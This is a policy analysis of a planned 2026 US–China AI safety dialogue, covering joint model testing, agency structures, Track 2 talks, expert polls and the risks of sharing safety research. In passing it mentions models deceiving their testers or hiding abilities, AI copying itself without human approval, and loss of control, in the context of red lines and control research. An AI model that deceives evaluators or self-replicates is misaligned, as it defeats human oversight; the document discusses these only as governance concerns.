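*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies risks of cooperation that matter much more between rivals than between allies. Joint safety research could help the weaker side catch up or could expose secrets, and one side could hide a backdoor in shared software. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers are especially sensitive, because a good test reveals what a government knows about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI may be more suitable subjects for cooperation.

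The network's first test, which resembled the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, would probably transfer best to US-Chinese work. It used public questions and a model anyone could download, so American and Chinese teams could repeat it by each running their own software and exchanging only the settings and the model's answers.

When Singapore's score came out more than six points below the American one, the institutes looked for a technical cause and found it. In a similar test between the United States and China, American officials who received an unexpectedly low score from Beijing might instead suspect China of hiding a model's abilities, and Chinese officials could suspect the same of Washington. The two sides would need to agree before the test on which records to exchange if their scores differed.

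Loose accounting of who contributes what would also be harder to copy in a dialogue with China. Washington can skip a joint test with its allies and read the report later, and the allies have kept working with it. China can read the same report, so a bilateral dialogue has to offer Beijing something beyond the network's published methods, such as a warning about a current threat. Washington is likely to want something specific in return.

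Brookings regrets that the network excludes China, but considers the network an instructive model for eventually bringing other countries into the US–China dialogue. Chinese membership seems unlikely while CAISI's stated reasons for taking part include countering authoritarian influence. The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese, but with speakers from its own members.

Scientists have found cooperation easier than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has remained so. But those researchers choose their partners and mostly work on material they can publish. Officials can do neither, so the network's pace is a more realistic guide for them. Ten friendly governments needed 20 months to agree on a guide to one of the simpler kinds of AI test.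 A single comparison of scores on a public model would be a fair first-year target for the 2026 AI Dialogue, but it would be unreasonable to call the dialogue a failure for not producing a common testing standard in that time.

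## Who has the expertise and who has the authority

Before American and Chinese testers could compare scores on a public model, each government would have to choose its testers and decide what they may disclose. Someone would then need the power to act on the results. No single office on either side can do all of this. In a mid-2026 analysis, Asia Society sorted the agencies by five functions, which the table also uses, and found that no agency performed all five.

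| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical testing** | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories; National Security Agency | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, several of them CnAISDA members |
| **National-security review** | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; armed forces |
| **Industrial policy** | Commerce Department; White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
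| **Diplomacy** | Treasury; State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| **Political decision** | The president | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

The Cyberspace Administration of China doesn't fit neatly into any row, because no American agency has a comparable job.

### Washington's testers and officials

CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other US government body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, took over. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

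The Energy Department has a narrower specialty in nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help spread them. Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be an easier early topic than hacking, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire them. If talks began there, the laboratories' experts would be hard to leave out, although they also have the most secrets to protect.

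The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. It has AI experts and is far more influential within the government than CAISI, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the opening meetings. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, has tried to take the lead on advanced models, though its usual work is network defense.

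The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, sets up a process that brings these agencies together. National-security agencies work with CAISI on a classified test of models' hacking ability. If a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", its developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order narrows the gap between testers and security officials, but developers may decline to give access. American delegates also couldn't easily explain a classified test to Chinese delegates.

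The government soon used a much stronger power, export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later an order restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public, Brookings reports. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. Officials can therefore stop a release in practice, but they did so with rules written for exports, and no agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need a government review.

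The diplomats are even further from the testing. Bessent leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump put him in charge of, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle with the many agencies that want to take part. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) names three participants in the New York talks, Bessent, He Lifeng and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, all of whom handle economic affairs. Bessent's authority is also limited. When asked in May about approvals to sell H200 AI chips, he said that he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

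The State Department's arms-control bureau would be a natural choice for talks on military AI, but a less obvious one for talks on testing commercial products.

Later decisions have brought companies closer to the government without settling who is in charge. A June memo told security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and protect advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice-president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new American regulator with power over model releases therefore looks unlikely for now.

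### Beijing's regulators and planners

China, by contrast, has a strong regulator but no strong central tester. Companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, and developers of large base models must undergo security assessments. But the agency deals mainly with online content and data. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

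Responsibility for the rest of AI policy is spread widely:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after manufacturers and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Public Security polices network security, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence.
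- The armed forces have had teams in several cities since 2018 that look for commercial technology with military uses.

The foreign ministry can speak for China on principles but can't give orders to any of these bodies. It relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua. The commerce ministry has real power over exports, though the planning ministry can step in on sensitive cases.

He Lifeng outranks the officials in both ministries, but he is one of several vice-premiers and is mainly responsible for finance and trade. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. If Bessent and He Lifeng agreed that both countries would run the same test before releasing a model, neither could carry out the promise alone. Bessent would need CAISI to run the test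 and the companies to volunteer their models. He Lifeng would need cooperation from a regulator and from laboratories that answer to other leaders.

### An agency opposite a network

If CAISI and CnAISDA each sent five people to discuss testing, the Americans would all work for one agency, which has its own testers and agreements with five large developers. The Chinese delegates might come from five institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

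If the Americans described a flaw in one of their methods, they could fairly ask how CnAISDA handled the same problem. But each Chinese expert could answer only for their own institution, and nobody present could instruct the other institutions to change their tests. The Americans might also worry about where the information would go. Since 2025, the US has restricted exports to one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, through its Entity List.

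The dialogue lacks someone who can collect an answer from all the members and promise to act on it. Without that person, the exchange would stay lopsided even if more Chinese experts joined and the meeting looked balanced.

The American side also has a weakness, because CAISI depends on companies for access and cannot promise that they will accept a change. But Asia Society also found that CAISI has tester relationships inside the leading companies that its Chinese counterparts do not appear to match.

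Beijing could solve much of this by naming one or two laboratories as official testers and having a ministry confirm in writing what they may share. Asia Society hopes the dialogue itself will push China towards a smaller group with more power. Until then, Washington might do better to ask for a particular laboratory than for CnAISDA as a whole.

Access to models is a harder problem. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without using it. In Washington, that can sound like a request for American technology. CAISI's closeness to American companies also makes Beijing more likely to see those companies as part of the US security state.

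### Institutions or political will?

Asia Society argues that weak institutions may be a more immediate obstacle to cooperation than mistrust, though it accepts that mistrust is fundamental. The rival view is that leaders can find the right people whenever they really want results. Kyle Chan of Brookings leans toward this view in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), where he stresses the need for a "green light from the top in China".

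Several events suggest that political will matters more than expertise. The incident channel went from an American proposal to an agreement between presidents in five days, without either side creating a new agency. The US executive order on testing came only eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue had plenty of experts, but Chinese leaders refused the official talks that those experts apparently recommended.

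Political will has been less effective than technical expertise at producing anything beyond announcements. Biden and Xi both endorsed AI talks in 2023, but their officials met only once. When American, British and Singaporean testers got different scores from the same model, they had staff who could compare the code and find the error.

The two explanations are also hard to separate. A leader can endorse a dialogue while giving up almost nothing, so a failure to staff it could mean that the right institution doesn't exist or that the leader never cared much. Giving up skilled staff, money or control over information is better evidence of will. Asia Society's explanation would look much stronger if Trump and Xi assigned experts to a joint test and the work still stalled between agencies, and weaker if the existing agencies completed the test without reform.

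Political will may also fade. Bessent said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 9% that month and about 3% in early October. If Bessent is right, American interest in talks could fall as the gap closes, which is a reason to set up working relationships while both presidents support them.

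### Building a delegation

Neither government has published a list of delegates for the 2026 AI Dialogue. Several arrangements could bring expertise and authority closer together.

**The US delegation could have a political head and a technical head.** Brookings wants Washington to match the rank of any senior Chinese politician and also send qualified experts from the main agencies. This is an obvious precaution after the mismatch in Geneva. It works best if the technical head can get a decision from the political head during the meeting. But a Treasury secretary can't make commitments for the NSA, so the two heads would need written instructions from the president on what each agency has agreed to share.

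Standing technical groups could keep working between summits. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for "regularized and structured contact", with testing standards as a practical subject. Brookings likewise favors frequent contact between government specialists, who would share methods without bargaining over them. But experts may produce good advice that nobody uses, as happened in the nuclear dialogue. One safeguard would be to require the political heads to answer each recommendation within, say, 60 days.

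**Company specialists.** Bessent has said the government consults Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer from one of them could explain a failure better than most officials, but might also favor rules that hurt a competitor or learn useful details about a Chinese one. Specialists could therefore come from several rival companies, disclose their shareholdings, answer technical questions without negotiating, and leave the room when the discussion turns to export controls or a competitor's accident. Excluding everyone with a company background would be safer but would sacrifice expertise, as the removal of Burns suggests. Chinese company experts should face the same rules.

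In 2018 the US Trade Representative invited public comments before trade negotiations with Japan. A similar request before AI talks could draw comments from hospitals, power companies and academics whom the government would not think to ask. Chinese officials would read the comments too, while American officials would probably get nothing comparable from China. The government should therefore ask which dangers matter most without revealing what it plans to offer.

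**Staff who outlast an administration.** Zhuang has led the Cyberspace Administration since 2018, and the American presidency has changed hands twice in that time. For continuity, career officials could serve as deputy heads of the technical groups and keep a written record for their successors. But Guest and colleagues note that a fixed team makes fewer new contacts. A group of 12 that replaced four people a year could bring in new contacts and still have eight members with some experience.

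Standing groups with career deputies would probably help most, since they address both the lack of technical contact and the loss of staff after elections. Public comment would help least because it can improve an agenda but gives nobody the authority to carry it out.

### What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue supplies

Governments that lack suitable experts can draw on experts from Track 2 dialogues. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum that July. By January 2025 it had held 11 rounds, in third countries or online, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American team. Xiao Qian said the Chinese side drew on a pool of almost 30 experts, who did not all attend every meeting.

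Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) records a public event where participants explained their methods. They published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off the conversation. The teams also exchanged written memos before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue and went on to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other is rushing ahead without understanding these failures, each has a reason to cut corners too. A memo can show that the other side does understand them.

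The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider designed many of them, writing the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences between their proposals showed what each feared most.

Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the terminology group, said its members discussed phrases such as "meaningful human control" partly to learn why the two countries understood them differently. They were encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which had needed about ten years to produce a shared nuclear glossary. Officials do not seem to have adopted the AI glossary, since the two governments still used different names for the technology in September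 2026.

Kahl linked the dialogue to Biden and Xi's endorsement in Lima of the principle that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, which the dialogue's participants had already agreed on. The order of events fits this account, and a former Pentagon official was well placed to pass the idea on. But Washington had already taken this position in 2022, so American officials did not need the dialogue to come up with it. The dialogue may have helped to persuade Beijing, but only Chinese documents or testimony could show that. Xiao was more modest and said that tension between the two countries had limited the dialogue's progress.

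### Did officials listen?

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* provides better evidence of contact with officials. It describes a Track 2 meeting held around the time of the Geneva talks in May 2024. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI center. They met Pentagon policy and technology officials before the trip and arranged to report back afterwards.

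In one of their exercises, a weapon killed a pilot from the other country because its algorithm made a mistake. The participants concluded that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how it had tested the weapon. They then drafted testing standards, including ways to investigate an accident so that the other country could trust the findings.

One participant, speaking anonymously, claimed that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, but the participant has a stake in the answer. The same person said that Americans could brief their old colleagues over a beer, and could only hope that the Chinese did the same. But Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American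 ones on average, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Such ties may help ideas reach Beijing, but they can also limit what Chinese participants feel free to say.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin from China. The scientists issued joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

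It is harder to show that officials used these statements. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued by a national standards committee in September 2025, also covers loss of control and nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Those worries were common by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that the statements influenced it. The people involved may have had more influence than the statements. Yao was one of the senior figures who backed the creation of CnAISDA, so he helped shape the network that American testers may soon deal with.

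Asia Society says that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with these Chinese experts, even at international meetings both attended. It recommends watching whether Beijing's delegation includes Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a UN advisory body on AI. His presence would suggest that China wanted a technical discussion, but the Americans would still need to find out whether anyone with authority listens to him.

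## What experts advise on topics and terms

Researchers have looked for suitable topics by comparing the two countries' documents on AI and by asking participants in earlier talks. Experts agree less on the terms, particularly whether either side should make commitments and whether it should share only if the other does.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The documents include regulations, technical standards, two proposals for a Chinese AI law, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what officials and companies tell audiences at home.

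Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and picked out 430 relevant passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk and 13 ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap in each category. A "strong" rating meant most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant it also had important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different views. The table shows the main ratings.

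| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
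| **Weak** | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Dangerous capabilities, the subject of most proposals for government talks, got only a moderate rating. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed the reference from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American policy was more concerned with whether a model makes building a weapon easier than it would be with the internet alone. Both countries could therefore truthfully say they test for chemical dangers while measuring different things.

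*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a policy paper based on the same research, matches topics to types of talks. It advises officials to discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep models away from non-state actors. It suggests that standards bodies discuss reliability and adversarial testing, that industry groups discuss labels showing where a picture or video came from, and that Track 2 meetings cover newer ideas.

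Overlap in written positions is a weak guide to what governments will agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that talks are not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. The two countries agreed most on matters such as reliability, which each can improve without the other's help.

The American documents also became outdated quickly. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper was published.

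Events since then have not followed the ratings closely either. The Geneva talks took place while the researchers were still analyzing the documents, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade despite moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities. In 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, although their documents had overlapped only weakly on disclosure.

### What thirteen experts thought would work

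Before Xi's visit in September 2026, Kimmel polled 13 people with experience of US–China talks. Seven were former US officials who had joined official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were participants in Track 2 work on AI safety. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks from AI.

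Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- the risk that models help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive harm
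- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. A working group could start with information that the governments would lose little by sharing, then move on to closer cooperation.

On nuclear risk, officials can build on the 2024 Lima statement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views aisafetychina summarized, wants other nuclear powers to join it. Sun also wants agreed red lines on AI in nuclear command systems, because a complete ban would be unrealistic.

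The two groups probably differ because of their experience. Former officials have watched talks collapse over Taiwan, a balloon and the bombing of an embassy. Track 2 participants meet people who have chosen to attend, and neither side needs instructions from its government. The officials may be better judges of what governments will do, though most of their experience predates the AI incidents that made both governments more interested in talking.

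Kimmel found the former officials through personal contacts and the Track 2 participants through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. Both groups are also so small that one person can change a result. If "above 50%" means an average above 3, the middle of the scale, seven ratings totaling 22 would meet that threshold, but they would fall below it if one person had given a score two points lower. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, a gap between the groups of less than about 1.2 points on any single topic could easily be due to chance. The consistent gap across topics is better evidence, but the same 13 people rated all of them, so one or two optimists could have raised many scores.

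All the officials polled were American, so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. The poll also does not independently confirm Siddiqui and colleagues' choice of topics, because Kimmel took some of the topics from them.

### Pressure first, limits later

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that mutual limits on AI will eventually be necessary but that China would not keep to them now. He says China has little reason to accept or obey limits as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

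McGuire would therefore change China's incentives before negotiating. In May 2026 he put the American lead at eight months and estimated that much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. China would make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies that year, so it still depended on American chips. If the gap grew, he expects China would come to fear American models and accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on America's. It would comply because superior American models could help detect cheating. Until then, the two countries could hold talks limited to safety.

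Brookings criticizes McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. The criticism is only partly fair, because he wrote that Trump's aim in Beijing should be to create the conditions for an agreement, not to reach one. He also considers the alternatives worse: loosening controls and relying on China's goodwill, or waiting for a disastrous shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within a year by the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

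However, pressure could have the opposite effect. Kimmel points out that China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating while behind, and it might do the same with AI. A bigger lead would also weaken America's reasons to accept limits. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the leading side was more tempted to cheat, and McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in such negotiations. It is unclear what would then make the United States keep its commitments.

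The best Chinese models also came closer to American ones on benchmarks between May and October 2026. McGuire could reply that the controls were full of loopholes, since Chinese companies could still buy some American chips, smuggle others or rent them abroad. The US restrictions of November 2026 cover rented chips, which allows a partial test of that argument. If he is right, the American lead should start to grow and Beijing should become more willing to discuss limits.

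### Sharing without a bargain

In their July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose that government specialists use the dialogue to compare methods, not to negotiate. Neither side would adopt a test or restrain its companies in exchange for a concession. The first topics could be hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on model releases might follow once the two sides had some trust.

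Their plan draws on the idea of parallel action from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Sheehan expects governments to make the most important decisions at home and out of self-interest, and he wants talks to improve those decisions. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced models for longer. Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models, and have written rules for labeling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots.

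Sheehan's approach does not require trust. The Americans have no reason to believe a Chinese official who claims to take a danger seriously, but a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and built safeguards, which can ease the pressure to cut corners.

Parallel action fails when a safety measure leaves both countries better off only if both adopt it. Suppose a measure sets the country that adopts it back 3 points, perhaps because its companies have to release models later, but benefits each country by 2 points by lowering the risk of disaster. A country that acts alone loses a point, though each would gain a point if both acted. Without a bargain, neither has a reason to adopt the measure.

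Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, but he argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now and that neither country yet knows how to keep more powerful models safe. Much of the work benefits whoever does it, whether or not rivals do the same. One example is learning to detect when a model is deceiving its testers.

Another danger is that each side will share only what it loses nothing by revealing. Kyle Chan's idea of "selective sharing", which China Daily reported in October 2026, allows for this at first. The American and Chinese governments would discuss a few incidents of concern, including ones already in the news, before trying to negotiate what each must disclose. Evaluators could then check whether the exchanges became more useful over time. If officials were still discussing only press reports after a year, selective sharing would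 have failed.

### Whether to sign anything

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, supports talks but opposes formal limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* cites as warnings two treaties that left the countries that complied worse off. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, but Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built without restriction, while other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street argues that limits on AI would be even harder to police, because AI has no measure equivalent to a battleship's tonnage.

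These two treaties are not typical of all agreements. The United States and Russia both met New START's limits in 2018, and each side had inspectors to check, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention had none. R Street's explanation that cheating was easy to do and hard to detect supports the narrower advice not to sign limits that nobody can check.

R Street also praises the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up through a signed agreement. The institute could consistently accept a signed procedure for warnings, since it objects to enforceable limits on AI. Leaving everything unsigned also has drawbacks. After Shenzhen, Bessent described the agreement on military AI in two different ways, and there was no text to check which was right.

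### Publishing safety research without getting any back

The liberal Center for American Progress would go furthest in sharing research without getting any in return. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it proposed that the two governments jointly declare that alignment and control research should be public. Alignment research aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and control research aims to keep models within limits even if they pursue other goals. The center added that the United States might want to publish some of this work even if China did not reciprocate.

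The argument is that an American lab gains little by keeping a control method secret if a Chinese lab then loses control of its own model. China's most widely used models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. If their developers adopted an American safety method, users everywhere would benefit, including in the United States. The US government followed similar reasoning when it told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons.

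The center also claims that better alignment is not a long-term competitive advantage. This is harder to defend, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product, and a military could use it in weapons. The center responds by limiting the policy to alignment and control and continuing to protect other technology, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Outsiders could at least check whether publication worked, because Chinese developers release technical papers with many of their models. Researchers could publish a method and look in those papers a year later for signs that Chinese companies had used it. The September agreement's passages on AI contain no declaration about open research, but they do include an incident channel, which the center had also proposed.

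### Terms from Beijing

Chinese experts worry less about signing an agreement than about who writes it. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai Cuihong proposes three principles, the first of which is reciprocity. Cai says China could support common formats for evaluations, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. It could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety checks that became "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

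Cai's position rules out much less than it seems to. Comparing scores on a public model, for example, would not expose anyone's training data. But Cai's position would seriously hinder the mutual limits McGuire hopes for, since inspectors may need access to such material to find out whether a developer has broken a rule. American companies would probably object to intrusive audits too.

Cai's second principle is that talks need boundaries, so that security does not become a reason to restrict ordinary AI products, open models or scientists' travel. Her third is that they should be open to other countries, with roles for the United Nations and developing countries. This conflicts with the American position on global governance.

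Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it adds restrictions on Chinese AI. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda, so American officials have shaped most of the proposed topics.

Xiao suggests three groups of topics. The first, misuse by non-state actors, offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and could lead to a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The second, malfunctions of advanced models, would suit a regular technical working group. The third, which includes protecting children and retraining workers, may be the least politically sensitive. Discussing it would let the two governments show goodwill but would do little to prevent the disasters that prompted the talks.

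On 30 August 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set out tougher conditions. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), officials often use the account to signal policy. The post said that before any substantive talks, the United States had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for the two sides to decide together which dangers are real security threats and which are only competition.

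These demands have a fair argument behind them, since the exchange would be one-sided if American companies helped to define a dangerous model, China restricted its models accordingly and the American companies then set their own rules. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already met most of the first demand. Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but exempted Chinese open models from its voluntary testing framework, so American models faced tighter controls in the United States than Chinese ones did.

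That reply would probably not satisfy Beijing, because the framework was secret and voluntary. The independent audits the center also mentions come from an Illinois law and do not begin until 2028. Publishing the framework would give Chinese officials something to check, although the United States could reasonably ask them to show how China's rules apply to Chinese companies.

The post also seems to have been more an opening position than a firm condition, because Bessent and He discussed AI in New York three weeks later even though the United States had not introduced mandatory audits.

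### When a safety method also makes a model better

All these proposals involve sharing something, and what makes one country's AI safer may also make it more powerful. RAND's examples include training methods and tests that developers can reuse, and research into how models work internally. Scientists do this research mainly to make models safer, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which help companies that are short of advanced chips.

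Equal disclosures can therefore benefit one side more than the other. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each reveal a way to inspect a model's inner workings, and each method happens to reduce the computing needed for training by 10%. The American laboratory has plenty of chips, so it saves some money. The Chinese laboratory can't buy more chips, so the same reduction may let it train a model it couldn't train before. The exchange would look fair under specific reciprocity only if we ignored what each side could do with what it received.

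The advantage could also be China's. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with limited computing power, and future advances in safety may come from them.

Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capability. The United States would probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But RAND warns that people may also be tempted to use safer AI in more dangerous places. If a technique cuts accidents per use by 25%, but people trust the model more and use it a third more often, the total number of accidents doesn't change. Officials should therefore ask where a safer model would be used as well as how much safer it is.

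In January 2025, RAND argued that a lead of even a few months over China could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It accepted that there is some truth in the objection that secrecy is pointless because China's skilled researchers will soon discover the same methods themselves. As the gap between the two countries narrows, there is less reason to hide a method that a Chinese laboratory is about to find, but faster progress makes each month of delay more valuable.

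Bucknall and colleagues examined how much could leak in four areas of joint work. The table summarizes the main dangers and how to reduce them.

| Area | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared protocols** | One country shapes standards to favor its own companies | Write down practices both sides already know |
| **Verification methods** | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; one side hides a way to fake compliance | Check only agreed claims and develop the tools in public |
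| **Shared infrastructure** | A partner uses computers or software to build stronger models, or inserts a backdoor | Share general software for running tests |
| **Evaluation methods** | Experts reveal weapons knowledge or ways to bring out a model's full ability | Test for false or biased answers |

Even a simple instruction can be valuable to people who would misuse it. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products.

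Each side learns least from the topics that carry the least risk of leaking sensitive information. For example, a protocol is safe to share if both countries already know everything in it. But the four topics that did best in Kimmel's poll all concern weapons or the people who might use them, and tests for such dangers are among the most sensitive.

Officials can reduce this conflict by discussing what to test and what result should cause alarm, while keeping the tests themselves secret. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar distinction in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He argues that the two sides could compare how they organize red teams, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology they feed into models. Singer also wants the US government to consult AI developers, who can recognize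 valuable details that a diplomat would miss.

The leakage problem is smaller where both countries have already done the work. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Talks could start with results that both sides have published. Sharing definitions, lessons from regulation and warnings about a criminal group is also unlikely to strengthen either country's models. A warning may still expose how a government learned about the group, so intelligence officials would need to clear it first.

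### Chips, copied models and access

Most of these experts want to keep export controls out of the dialogue, including McGuire, who would tighten them, and Brookings, which takes no side. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety. Sheehan says safety work requires sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it is acting only to win a concession. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser controls.

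Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees, arguing in an interview with The Wire China that the chip export controls had failed and that the United States and China should reach an AI safety agreement. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for such an agreement. If the controls are losing their effect anyway, Washington should trade them for a concession while it can.

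Trading American chips for a Chinese promise about safety would be risky for the United States. China could use the chips for years, but the United States would have difficulty checking whether Chinese developers had kept the promise. Selling the chips in stages would reduce the risk, but only if each sale depended on a visible step, such as a published test.

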